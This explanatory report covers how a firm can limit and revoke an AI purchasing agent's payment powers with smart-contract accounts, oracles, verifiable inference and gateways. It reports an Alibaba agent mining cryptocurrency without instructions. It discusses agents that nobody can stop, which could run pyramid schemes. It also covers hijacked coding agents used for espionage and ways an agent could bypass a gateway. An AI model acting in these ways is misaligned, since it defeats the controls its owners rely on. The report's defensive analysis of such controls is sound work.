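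Signed messages are easier to overlook. The USDC contract accepts permits, which are signed messages that let another address withdraw a holder's tokens. Anyone can submit a permit, and the holder's account sends no transaction, so its payment rule never runs. A contract account has no private key to sign with, so the USDC contract calls the account's code to check the signature. If that code accepts any message signed with the agent's key, the agent can sign a permit for the whole balance. *EIP-7702 Phishing Attack* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists permits among the established tools of phishing, because a harmless-looking request can grant an effectively unlimited allowance. The firm can have its account reject all such messages from the agent, but then the agent can't use payment systems such as x402 that rely on similar messages.

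### What Bybit's signers approved

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept ether in a multi-signature wallet, a contract that acts only when several owners have signed. Thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange on or about 21 February 2025, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

The signers saw a routine transfer on a website run by Safe, the company that provided the wallet. The thieves had altered the website's code, and NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* reconstructs the change. The site worked normally for most users, but when it detected one of Bybit's signers, it kept a copy of the intended transaction, sent a different one for signing, and then restored the original data. The hardware devices that held the signers' keys therefore received a different transaction from the one the website displayed.

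The altered transaction made the wallet run another contract's code with the power to change the wallet's records. This replaced the wallet's code and gave the thieves control of the money. The wallet contract had worked correctly. It checked that enough owners had signed the exact transaction it was about to execute, and at least three had, but it had no data on what their screens had shown.

The thieves had reached the website through one of Safe's developers. According to a Safe statement in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), they compromised the developer's laptop and stole login tokens that let them bypass multi-factor authentication. They had broken into the laptop on 4 February, 17 days before the theft. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes an interim report that Bybit released from the investigators Sygnia.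 Sygnia traced the malicious code to Safe's systems and found no intrusion into Bybit's, according to DL News' *Hack of wallet provider is behind $1.4bn Bybit theft, investigation finds*.

Requiring several signatures helps most when the signers make mistakes independently. If three signers each had an independent 1% chance of approving a bad transaction, all three would approve it one time in a million (0.01³). Bybit's signers relied on the same website, so one intrusion deceived them all. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* concludes that multi-signature wallets are not secure if someone can deceive the signers. The signers could have compared the details on the website with those on their hardware devices, but according to an expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the devices.

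Bybit was not the first victim of this method. *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, by the security company CertiK, compares the case with the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which neither manual checks nor simulations revealed the false display. The firm would have the same weakness if its finance manager approved large payments on a page that came from the agent's server.

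### Malicious EIP-7702 grants

Qi and colleagues point out that the authorisation an owner signs under EIP-7702 contains no expiry date, spending limit or list of permitted actions. The code it installs stays until someone replaces or removes it. It stays even if the transaction that installed it reverts, although a revert normally undoes a transaction's changes.

*Who Swept My ETH?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how thieves use such grants on Ethereum. The researchers looked for plain payments of ether to accounts with active grants, where the installed code immediately sent ether on to someone else. They found 508 contracts this way, and three experts agreed that all were malicious. Of 6,680,498 valid grants between May 2025 and February 2026, 4,668,209 (69.9%) named one of these contracts.

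This percentage overstates the danger to a typical account. About a third of the accounts with grants (607,694 of more than 1.85 million) had malicious ones, with an average of nearly eight each. Thieves took 122.98 ether from 5,745 victims, fewer than 1% of the affected accounts, and may have spent up to 48.6 ether on fees. These figures leave out stolen tokens and thefts on other chains.

Most of the thieves probably had the private keys already. In a collection of 4,189 addresses with leaked keys, 4,081 had received malicious grants. Of all malicious grants, 83.5% were followed by another, which suggests that several thieves held the same keys. A thief with the key can empty an account without EIP-7702, but a malicious grant also captures later deposits automatically.

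One account with a publicly known private key was involved in 28% of the recorded attacks. It holds about 3,480 USDT, another dollar-backed token, but they are frozen. People who don't know this send ether to the account to pay the fee for withdrawing the tokens, and code that a thief has installed takes it. Thieves competed so hard for these deposits that the account made 98,559 grants in ten months.

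About 99% of the affected accounts still had malicious code at the end of the study. Li and colleagues interpret this as victims not responding, although many owners may have abandoned their accounts. Removing the code achieves little if a thief has the key, because the thief can install it again. The researchers advise owners to move their remaining assets to a new address and ask regular senders to stop paying the old one.

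Qi and colleagues studied several chains and found that contracts linked to crime received nearly half of all authorisations. Their loss figures are hard to reconcile, because one victim lost more than 3,300 ether while the two most damaging contracts took a little over 400 each. For the firm, both studies are a stronger reason to protect the original key than to avoid EIP-7702.

### Revoking the agent's permission

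Suppose the firm notices a payment it cannot explain and decides to revoke the agent's permission. The revocation has four steps:

1. An employee signs a transaction with the owner's key. If the agent has a session key, the transaction removes it from the account. If the agent has a delegation, the firm cannot take back the signed message, so the transaction has to make the delegation manager record it as cancelled.
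2. The transaction waits in the public pool. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds, so a transaction with an adequate fee usually waits less than half a minute.
3. A validator includes the transaction in a block. From that point on, the account rejects the agent's requests.
4. The block becomes final. Ethereum groups slots into epochs of 32, which last 6.4 minutes, and finality normally takes 13 to 19 minutes, depending on the block's position in its epoch.

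Algithami warns that anyone can see pending transactions. A thief who has copied the agent's key might see the pending revocation and offer a higher tip to have more payments executed first. The firm can avoid this by sending the revocation privately to a company that assembles blocks. Payments still pending when the revocation takes effect will fail, because the account checks the permission when it executes them. Until the block containing the revocation is final, there is a small chance that the nodes will switch to another version of the latest blocks and the revocation will have to wait to be included again.

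The firm can calculate the most it could lose. Let *d* be the number of UTC calendar days from the theft of the key to the revocation's inclusion, counting the first and the last, and let *u* be the amount the agent had already spent on the first day. The thief can spend at most

*E* = 1,000*d* − *u*

Suppose a thief copies the key at 18:00 on Friday, when the agent has already spent 850 USDC of its 1,000 USDC daily limit. The firm notices at 9:00 on Monday, and the revocation enters a block half a minute later. The thief has had access on four calendar days, so can spend up to 4,000 − 850 = 3,150 USDC. If the firm had noticed immediately, the thief could have spent at most 150 USDC, or 1,150 if midnight had passed before the revocation took effect.

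Ethereum's delay matters much less than how long the firm takes to notice. A thief can use up a day's cap in one block, so revoking in 12 seconds instead of 12 minutes often saves nothing. The thief can still send money only to the three suppliers, but might be working with one of them. With an ordinary account, the thief could take the entire balance in the first block.

### Permissions that survive a revocation

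The purchasing agent may have passed part of its permission to a second agent. In MetaMask's design, cancelling the firm's delegation also stops the second agent, because its payments depend on that delegation. If the second agent has its own session key, the firm has to remove it separately. Token approvals also remain in force, because they are stored in the USDC contract rather than in the firm's account.

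Removing the code from an account converted under EIP-7702 disables its session keys, because the code that checked them is gone. But the list of keys stays in the account's storage, so an old key could work again if the firm later reinstalls the same contract without clearing the list.

If the account has the same address on other chains, the firm has to revoke the permission on each of them. EIP-7702 also lets an owner sign one authorisation for all chains. Qi and colleagues tested such an authorisation for malicious code on three local test chains. All three accepted it, and the code took all the tokens and nearly all the ether from the account on each. An authorisation works only on chains where its nonce matches the account's. The test used new accounts with matching nonces, but an account in regular use usually has a different nonce on each chain, which limits the danger. However, an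 old authorisation could become valid on another chain months later, when the account's nonce there reaches the right number.

Services outside the chain may still rely on a permission after it has been revoked. A supplier's order system might check the agent's permission every morning, then ship goods during the day before being paid. If the firm revokes the permission at 10:00, a payment at 11:00 will revert, but the goods may already have shipped. The supplier can reduce this risk by checking the chain again before each shipment. The firm can also grant shorter permissions, which expire everywhere unless it renews them.

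### Who can change the rules

Revocation requires someone with power over the account, and a thief may gain the same power. How much damage the thief can do depends on who can change the account's code and how quickly.

| Design | If a thief gets one owner's key | If someone finds a fault in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the code | The thief has only the powers that the code gives the owner | The firm has to move its money to a new account |
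| The owner can change it at once | The thief can remove every rule in one transaction | The firm can repair it at once |
| Changes take effect after two days | The firm can cancel the change, if it notices in time | The fault remains for two days, and the pending repair may reveal it |
| Three of five people have to agree | One key is not enough | The repair has to wait for three people |

A two-day delay protects the firm only if someone watches for pending changes and can cancel them. It is also useless if the owner's key can withdraw the money directly. A committee of five removes the dependence on one key, but its members might all rely on the same false display, as happened at Bybit.

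The firm can combine fast revocation with slow expansion. Let *C* be the set of payments that the current policy allows and *C*′ the set that a new policy would allow. The account applies the new policy at once if

*C*′ ⊆ *C*

and otherwise after two days. The firm can then remove a supplier or cancel the agent's key immediately, but has to wait before it can add a supplier or raise a cap. The contract can check such changes by comparing lists and numbers. It has no general way to determine whether new code is stricter than the old, so every change of code should wait. With this rule, Bybit could have made routine transfers immediately and would have had two days to discover that its wallet was about to receive new code.

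The firm could also create an emergency key that can only stop payments. An employee could keep this key within easy reach, because anyone who stole it could interrupt the firm's purchases but not take its money. The main drawback of the arrangement is that the agent can't pay a new supplier for two days.

### Agents whose keys no human holds

Some developers build agents whose keys no human can read. The agent's program runs in protected hardware, which creates the key and is designed never to release it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) gives the example of ElizaOS, a toolkit for building agents, and Oasis, a network of computers with such hardware. Developers can use the two together to run agents that hold cryptocurrency and create contracts on Ethereum.

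Developers call such agents "trustless" because customers do not have to trust the operator with the key. A developer who holds a trading agent's key could steal customers' money, or lose it by letting the key leak. A key that never leaves the hardware prevents both, provided the hardware is secure. A decentralised network could also keep the agent running if the developer's company closed.

Marino and Juels consider this independence dangerous. Their argument covers all agents with access to cryptocurrency and smart contracts, including those whose keys humans hold, and describes three new routes to harm:

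- Autonomy: no bank can freeze an agent's ether or reverse its payments, and usually nobody can delete a harmful contract that it has created.
- Anonymity: investigators may be unable to trace an address to the agent or even tell that an agent is involved.
- Automaticity: a contract can guarantee payment to people who help the agent, including people who would not otherwise trust it or do not know that it is an AI system.

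In one example, a person tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract. Even if the operator shuts the agent down, the contract can continue to take money from victims. If the agent runs on a decentralised network, there may be no operator who can shut it down, and the agent can spend the proceeds on further schemes.

Marino and Juels acknowledge several limits to this argument. Exchanges can identify their customers, issuers can freeze tokens such as USDC, and the public record of transactions can help investigators. Critics could also say that these are familiar blockchain crimes with a new perpetrator. They answer that agents can operate at a much larger scale, make mistakes, and pursue goals nobody gave them. The evidence for an agent that nobody can stop is still thin. The incidents they cite include Lobstar Wilde's accidental transfer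 and an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions, and both agents had known developers.

The firm can keep control of its account even if nobody holds the agent's key. The purchasing agent could have a session key that no employee can read, which would make the key harder to steal. The firm would hold the owner's key and could still stop the agent at any time by revoking the session key.

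A trading agent with many customers is a harder case, because the customers may not want the developer to hold the owner's key. The contract could instead let a committee stop trading and return each customer's share, but not send the money elsewhere. Marino and Juels call for research on similar safeguards, including spending limits, human co-signatures and kill switches. Developers who want code that nobody can change have to include these safeguards before launch.

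## How a contract learns facts from outside the chain

Suppose the firm wants its account to pay for goods only after they have arrived. The account can apply its own limits without help, but information about the delivery must come from an oracle, a service that reports outside facts to a contract. In the simplest case, the carrier signs a message stating that order 5120 arrived at 14:05 on 3 June, and the firm's account checks the signature against the carrier's public key.

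A valid signature proves that the carrier's key signed this exact message. The account can reject the message if it is too old, and can record the order number so that nobody can reuse the message to release a second payment. None of this shows that the goods arrived. If the driver left the parcel at the wrong address, the carrier's system would produce the same message with an equally valid signature.

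### Single reporters, committees and challenges

A contract that relies on a single reporter accepts any report signed with that reporter's key, so it depends on the reporter to be honest and careful and to keep the key safe. A reporter that submits a false report risks only what it can lose afterwards, such as a customer or a deposit. That risk may be enough for a carrier and a payment of 150 USDC, but it is weak protection when a single reported number controls millions of dollars.

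For numbers, a contract can ask a committee and take the median. Suppose a supplier's invoice is for 130 euros, and seven reporters submit the dollar price of a euro. Four are honest and submit 1.14, 1.15, 1.15 and 1.16, while three dishonest ones submit 9.00. In order, the reports are

1.14, 1.15, 1.15, **1.16**, 9.00, 9.00, 9.00

The median is the fourth report, so the account pays 150.80 USDC. The mean would have been about 4.51, for a payment of 587 USDC. If one more reporter joined the dishonest group, the group would control the fourth report and could set the price. Its best choice would be 1.53, which would bring the invoice to 198.90 USDC, just under the firm's cap of 200.

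A contract that takes the median of 2*f* + 1 reports can tolerate *f* dishonest reporters, because the median stays within the range of the honest reports. At least *f* + 1 reports are equal to the median or higher, and at most *f* of those are false, so at least one honest report is as high as the median. By the same argument, at least one is as low. To push the median outside the honest range, an attacker has to corrupt at least *f* + 1 reporters, which costs whatever those reporters together would lose or demand as a bribe.

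The number of dishonest reporters needed to set the price can be lower in practice. If the contract accepts a median once five of the seven reporters have responded, three dishonest ones can set the price whenever two honest ones are offline. If it waits for all seven, one silent reporter can block every update. Chainlink's status page for one such price feed, *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, lists the reporting companies, a minimum number of responses and a "deviation threshold" of 0.5%, the price change that triggers an update.

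The reporters also have to be independent. Seven companies that copy a price from the same exchange count as only one source. Xia and colleagues list a proposed standard, ERC-8033, for a council of AI agents that answers questions for contracts. Each agent puts down a deposit and commits to its answer before any agent reveals its own, so no agent can copy another. But agents that run the same model may still make the same mistake.

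A third design lets a report stand unless someone challenges it. Someone reports that order 5120 has arrived and puts down a deposit, and the contract waits, perhaps for two days. If nobody objects, it accepts the report. If someone objects and puts down a deposit too, an arbitrator decides, often by a vote, and the loser's deposit goes to the winner. For a false report to be rejected, at least one honest person has to know the truth and challenge the report in time, and the arbitrator has to be honest. Otherwise the contract accepts the false report and the person who made it gets the deposit back.

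Challenges work well for public facts such as election results, because many people can notice a false report. If a delivery never reaches the firm's warehouse, perhaps only the firm knows, so its own staff have to watch for false reports. An honest supplier also has to wait two days for its money.

### Moonwell's price of $1.12

On 15 February 2026, the lending platform Moonwell lost $1.78 million because one of its contracts used a correct number as if it meant something else. Moonwell's users deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens. If the collateral's value falls too low, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral of about the same value, plus a bonus. This process, called liquidation, protects lenders as long as the prices are right.

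One type of collateral was cbETH, a token issued by the exchange Coinbase that represents ether on deposit. Its price in dollars is the product of two numbers:

cbETH in dollars = cbETH in ether × ether in dollars

The new configuration left out the second factor. According to the project's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate". It therefore reported a price of about $1.12 instead of roughly $2,200. The ratio of 1.12 was accurate, and the lending contract correctly applied its rules using the $1.12 price.

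Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026) describes how automated programs repaid small debts to seize large amounts of collateral. They received a token worth $2,200 for each dollar or so they repaid. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, which would have covered only about $1,200 of debt at the false price. Most of the borrowers' loans remained unpaid, with little or no collateral behind them, which left the platform with $1.78 million in bad debt.

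About 181 borrowers also had net losses totaling $2.68 million, by Moonwell's own count, as reported in MPost's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident* (2026). Moonwell proposed to pay them about $310,000 at first and the rest out of future revenue.

Moonwell's monitoring detected the error, and the team quickly restricted new deposits and loans. But correcting the oracle required a vote and a waiting period that together took five days, so the harmful change stayed in force and liquidations continued.

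The faulty code listed Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, and Protos called it "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by AI. Xia and colleagues point out that Moonwell's post-mortem did not name AI-written code as the root cause. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy said that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that this code had no test to check whether the price was plausible.

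The contract could also have applied such a test itself by rejecting any price too far from the last one. A 50% limit would have rejected the $1.12 price, which was 99.95% below the previous $2,200, though a very strict limit would also reject the true price in a real crash. This kind of check also matters for systems such as Ghosh's, whose post-conditions hold only if the true price is within a narrow band around the reported one.

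Moonwell has also lost money when the reported price itself was wrong. In November 2025, a feed priced one wrsETH, another token based on ether, at about 1.65 million ether, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. An attacker began borrowing against wrsETH within 30 seconds.

In August 2026, someone manipulated the market instead. The attacker reportedly spent $7 million to drive up the price of MAMO, a token with little trading, and then borrowed against it (Harrison, 2026, *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*). The attacker lost an estimated $3.8 million reselling the MAMO but kept $8.7 million of the borrowed money, for a profit of about $5 million. More reporters would not necessarily have helped, because honest ones would have seen the inflated price too.

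Two accurate prices can also give a false result if they are from different moments. The lending platform Morpho investigated liquidations of about 14 ether in March 2025 after a user blamed manipulation. It replied in the forum thread *PYTH CBETH price feed is easily manipulated, resulted in me losing $33000* that updates to two prices had arrived at different times, which briefly distorted the ratio between them.

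### Four ways to check a model's answer

An oracle can also report the result of a computation. The firm might hire a service whose language model compares each invoice with the original order, and have its account pay only if the model approves. The service could save money by using a cheaper model than the one it advertises. A signed receipt would not help, because it comes from the party the customer wants to check, as *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out.

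| Method | What the checker needs | Steps | Output | What the firm has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution with deposits | The model's weights, the full prompt and the random numbers used | Several validators repeat the computation, and those who report a different result lose deposits | The result most of them report | Most validators are honest and really repeat the work |
| Result open to challenge | The same, but only for the challenger | The service posts a result and a deposit, and anyone can dispute it for a fixed time | The result that stands at the end | At least one honest challenger checks it in time |
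| Zero-knowledge proof | A fingerprint of the weights, the prompt, the answer and the proof | The service computes a proof, and the checker runs a short test on it | Valid or invalid | The mathematics, the checking program and the source of the fingerprint |
| Protected hardware | A hash of the approved program and the chip maker's public key | The chip hashes the program, runs it and signs the hash with the answer | A signed attestation | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |

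The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Companies with closed models keep them secret, so their customers cannot challenge a result by repeating the computation. Even with the weights, two computers that run the model correctly may give slightly different answers, because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. Validators therefore need either a fixed form of arithmetic or a rule for how much difference to accept.

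The contract can settle a challenge without running the whole model. In a common design, the service and the challenger first compare their results halfway through the computation. If the results match, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they reach a single step, which the contract can execute itself. A computation of a trillion steps takes about 40 rounds, because 2⁴⁰ is about a trillion. Xia and colleagues cite a system of this type that ran a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on ordinary PCs without graphics processors.

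The planned Validation Registry of ERC-8004 could record results from any of the four methods.

### The falling cost of zero-knowledge proofs

The zero-knowledge proofs in BAID don't cover the language model, but other zero-knowledge proofs can. The service running the model publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights while keeping the weights secret. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the answer from the given prompt.

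The main obstacle has been the time it takes to compute the proof. Xia and colleagues describe zkLLM (2024) as the first system to do this for a model with 13 billion parameters, in under 15 minutes for one pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). *DiFR* (2025) gives the time as 803 seconds, plus 986 seconds for committing to the model. A model can process a finished reply in one pass, so the 803 seconds come to about 0.4 seconds per token. *DiFR*'s estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token reply assumes a separate proof for every token.

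When *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested the public version of zkLLM on different hardware, 32 layers of a model took about 25.5 minutes. A 2025 preprint on a system called zkPyTorch reports 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, that figure is for a single processor core, and the preprint describes no experimental setup. The figure is therefore a poor basis for comparison with systems that use graphics processors.

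On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for provable inference developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. FlashProve proved about 110 tokens per second on one H100 data-centre graphics processor, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving a request of 1,024 tokens would take a little over nine seconds, and checking the proof takes another 17 seconds on ordinary processors.

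| System | Model | Reported time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | One A100 graphics processor |
| zkPyTorch, 2025 | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token | One processor core |
| FlashProve, November 2026 | 400 billion, with 17 billion active | About 0.009 seconds per token | One H100 and 24 processor cores |

These are the developers' own measurements, and better hardware explains part of the improvement. Producing a proof also still takes much more computation than producing an answer. FlashProve used 72 times as much graphics-processor time as a standard program running the same model without proofs, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) also gives figures for two competitors. VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens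 with the same model. Attestable's developers claim 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but have not published their code.

The firm could probably wait 26 seconds per invoice, but FlashProve has more serious limits than its speed. It handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so a long order with its correspondence would not fit. It proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually use floating-point arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. An honest service would therefore have to change how it runs its model before it could prove its replies.

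The checking program could also be wrong. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but the proof does not cover the fast program meant for everyday use. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and its running code describe the same system.

A FlashProve proof is also too large to send to a smart contract, since a proof for 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, far more than one Ethereum transaction can hold. Someone could check the proof off the chain and send the contract a signed result, but the contract would again depend on a single reporter. A developer could avoid this by computing a second, much smaller proof that the first one is valid and having the contract check that instead.

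### Checking only a sample

A service can save most of the time a full proof takes by proving only randomly chosen parts of its computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method in which the service commits to a record of all its intermediate results and then reveals only a few. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for Llama-2-7B, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove the same model's inference.

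The disadvantage is that a sample can miss a fault. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong and the checker examines *k* random parts, the chance of missing every wrong part is

(1 − σ)*ᵏ*

With half the work wrong and ten samples, the chance is about one in a thousand. But if the service computes its own random choices from its data, as it does when no checker takes part, it can privately try again until the choices suit it. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants the total chance of success to be at most 2⁻⁴⁰. For σ = 0.5, this requires

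2⁶⁴ × 0.5*ᵏ* ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰

so *k* has to be at least 104. Song's system takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the work. To catch a service that does a tenth of the work wrongly, it needs 691 from each.

Song's system also works with floating-point arithmetic, which removes one of FlashProve's main limits. However, it accepts any error below the threshold, and with the standard settings a service could replace almost half the tokens in its reply and still pass. The check would still reveal a service that used a cheaper model for the whole of a long report. It offers little protection for the firm's invoices, because changing one word from "reject" to "approve" releases the payment. Song has tested the full proof only on small models, and nobody else seems to have evaluated the system yet.

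### Attestation by protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs a program without letting the computer's other software read or change it. The chip hashes the program when it starts, then signs the hash together with the program's output, using a key held in the chip and certified by the manufacturer. If the firm knows the approved program's hash and the manufacturer's public key, it can check whether that program produced an answer.

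Running a model inside secure hardware is much faster than producing a zero-knowledge proof because the model runs almost normally. Xia and colleagues found that this is the method most widely adopted in industry. They cite bAI Fund, whose agents manage money entirely inside such hardware. But a firm that relies on this method has to trust the chip and its manufacturer. Song adds that it works only on certain processors, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

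The chip also has to resist physical attacks by its owner. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory, which cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for the other two. WireTap recovered the key that Intel's SGX hardware uses for its attestations, and TEE.fail extended such attacks to newer servers with faster memory. An operator with a stolen key can run a program on any computer and sign false attestations for it.

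Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts the data centre and wants protection from other software on the same machine. It does not help a firm that wants to check the operator, because the operator has physical access to the server. The firm could require the machine to be in a data centre run by another company, but it would then have to trust that company and would need evidence of where the machine is.

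### Proving what a website sent

Many facts that the firm needs are already on a website, such as the carrier's tracking page. When the purchasing agent opens this page over an encrypted connection, it can verify that the data came from the carrier's server. But a saved copy of the page would not prove this to a contract or to anyone else. The agent and the server use the same secret keys to encrypt and authenticate their messages, so the agent could have written the server's messages itself.

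To solve this, developers bring in a third party, often called a notary:

1. The agent connects to the carrier's website, but the agent and the notary each hold only a share of the agent's secret keys. Neither can forge a message from the server alone.
2. The server sends the page as usual. It does not need to know about the notary or change its software.
3. The agent commits to the encrypted data it has received, and only then does the notary release its share of the keys, so the agent can read the page but no longer change it.
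4. The notary signs the commitment. The agent can now reveal the line with the delivery status and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it belongs to the page, while keeping the rest, such as passwords, private.

The result is evidence that a particular server sent particular data during that session. It is reliable only if the notary did not collude with the agent, because together they hold the complete keys and can forge any page. It also depends on the certificates that link web addresses to servers. Using several notaries would make collusion harder, as using several reporters does.

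The contract also has to check where on the page the data appeared. If the carrier's website lets customers post comments, a supplier could write "order 5120 delivered" in one and obtain a valid proof that the carrier's server sent those words. The tracking page itself will also be wrong if the driver recorded the delivery by mistake.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Suppose the problems of cost, size and hardware were all solved, and the firm's contract could check a perfect proof for every answer. Let *M* be the approved model, *x* the text it received and *y* its answer. The proof would establish that

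*y* = *M*(*x*)

or, if the model uses randomness, that *y* is an answer that *M* could give to *x*.

The proof does not show that *x* is true. Like BAID's proofs, it is still valid if the model has read a forged delivery note. Song states that *FlashProve-Next* cannot prove that data from outside tools is true. The service could add a proof that the note came from the carrier's website, but the carrier could still be wrong.

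The proof also doesn't show that *y* was a good decision. If the approved model overlooks a duplicate invoice, the proof confirms only that the output came from that model. The firm can estimate how often the model makes such mistakes by testing it on old invoices. With a proof, the firm can then be sure it is still getting the model it tested, but the proof doesn't lower the error rate.

A service can also run the model repeatedly until it gets the answer it wants, then submit that answer with a valid proof, which ERC-8196 tries to prevent. If the model approves a certain false invoice 5% of the time, a service that runs it 20 times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one approval. The contract can prevent this by fixing the model's random numbers in advance, for example by deriving them from the invoice number and a value that the service could not predict.

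Finally, the proof covers the model's answer but not what anyone does with it. The model might reject an invoice while the service's software requests the payment anyway. The firm can prevent this for payments from its own account by having the contract accept only an answer that names the invoice, the recipient and the amount, and then pay that amount to that recipient. The firm can't use the contract to make a warehouse accept a delivery or a supplier send a replacement, even if a proven answer calls for it.

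## Actions that take place outside the chain

Suppose the purchasing agent has paid an approved supplier 150 USDC for printer paper, and every check in the firm's account has worked. The supplier might still ship nothing. The agent might email the firm's confidential price list to a stranger, or order more paper on the supplier's website, where the firm has an old customer account and pays by monthly invoice.

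| Event | What the contract can prevent | What the chain records |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier ships nothing | Later payments to this supplier, once someone reports the failure | The payment, but not the missing delivery |
| The agent emails the price list | Nothing | Nothing |
| The agent orders on the website | Payment of the invoice from this account, if it breaks a rule | Nothing until someone pays the invoice |

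Sending an email involves no blockchain transaction, so the smart contract account has nothing to check. If an agent places an order on a website, the account can block the payment, but the firm may still owe the money. Breaking into another organisation's systems doesn't require a blockchain transaction either. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) cites a state-sponsored espionage campaign against about 30 targets in which hijacked coding agents did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

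### Logs, reports and gateways

A firm can connect a contract to outside actions by logging them afterwards, releasing payment when they are reported, or sending them through a gateway.

The email server could log every message the agent sends, and the firm could publish a hash of the log on the chain once a day. Kodathala's system links its log entries by hash, as ERC-8196 does, but an administrator could still rebuild the whole log from the beginning. Outsiders would notice only if they had an earlier hash from a place the administrator could not alter, such as a contract. A log helps the firm find out what happened to the price list only after the list has been sent, and it misses any message sent through a server that keeps no log.

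*Agent-to-Agent Finance* proposes a fuller record for each payment, an "evidence envelope" that links the principal's mandate, the budget, the policy version, the quote, the payment and the delivery receipt. No common format for such records exists yet.

With the second method, the contract withholds payment until someone reports that the supplier has delivered. This gives the supplier a reason to deliver, but the contract depends on the report being true. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, describe a draft system that their company, XDC AI, would operate. A program reads the seller's order system and signs a receipt, and the contract stores the receipt's hash. The contract can reject a receipt dated after the deadline. They acknowledge that the receipt shows only what the order system reported, not that the seller delivered anything. Releasing payment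 on a report also works only for actions that someone expects to be paid for, so it would do nothing about the email.

A gateway is an off-chain program that an agent's actions must pass through, and it allows or refuses each one. For example, it can block an email before it is sent.

### One email through a gateway

Suppose a contract states that the agent may send email only to the three suppliers, and the firm puts a gateway in front of its email server. A message then goes through six steps:

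1. The agent's software sends the gateway the recipient, the text and any attachments, signed with the agent's key. It does not have the password for the email server.
2. The gateway checks the signature and makes sure that it has not already handled the same request.
3. The gateway reads the agent's current permission from a blockchain node. Reading a contract's data takes no transaction and costs no gas.
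4. The gateway compares the recipient with the addresses in the permission.
5. If the recipient is on the list, the gateway logs in to the email server and sends the message. Otherwise it returns an error.
6. The gateway records its decision in a log.

The contract only supplies the data in step 3. The gateway runs on an ordinary computer, where it compares the data and sends the email. If its program is faulty or someone who controls it ignores the list, the email goes out and no node can cancel it. By contrast, a forbidden USDC payment fails because every node runs the check itself.

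Enforcement also depends on the agent having no route around the gateway. If the agent can open a webmail page in its browser, or finds an old password in a shared folder, it can send messages without going through the gateway. As with the keys to an account, the agent can do anything that at least one route allows.

A gateway that saves the permission to avoid repeated lookups may keep sending email after the permission is revoked, and a supplier's order system may likewise keep shipping goods. The firm also has to decide whether the gateway should refuse or allow requests when it cannot reach a node. Refusing them all stops the agent's work, but allowing them all gives an attacker a reason to cut the connection.

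If the firm writes the rules and runs the gateway, it could keep the list in an ordinary database, where it would also stay private. A contract is more useful when several organisations rely on the same permission. A supplier's website could check in the contract whether the agent may place orders, so the supplier would not have to trust a database that the firm can change unnoticed. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) see such shared records as the main value of blockchains for agents, and add that a blockchain cannot determine by itself whether a tool call is safe.

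### A contract that approves each action

Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, built a system in which a contract both approves and records outside actions. It uses Hyperledger Fabric, software for blockchains that only approved participants can join. A language model proposes an action, and the contract checks that the agent is on a list and that the action's values are within set bounds. If both checks pass, the contract records an approval. A separate program waits for an approval, then calls the outside service and writes a hash of the result to the chain.

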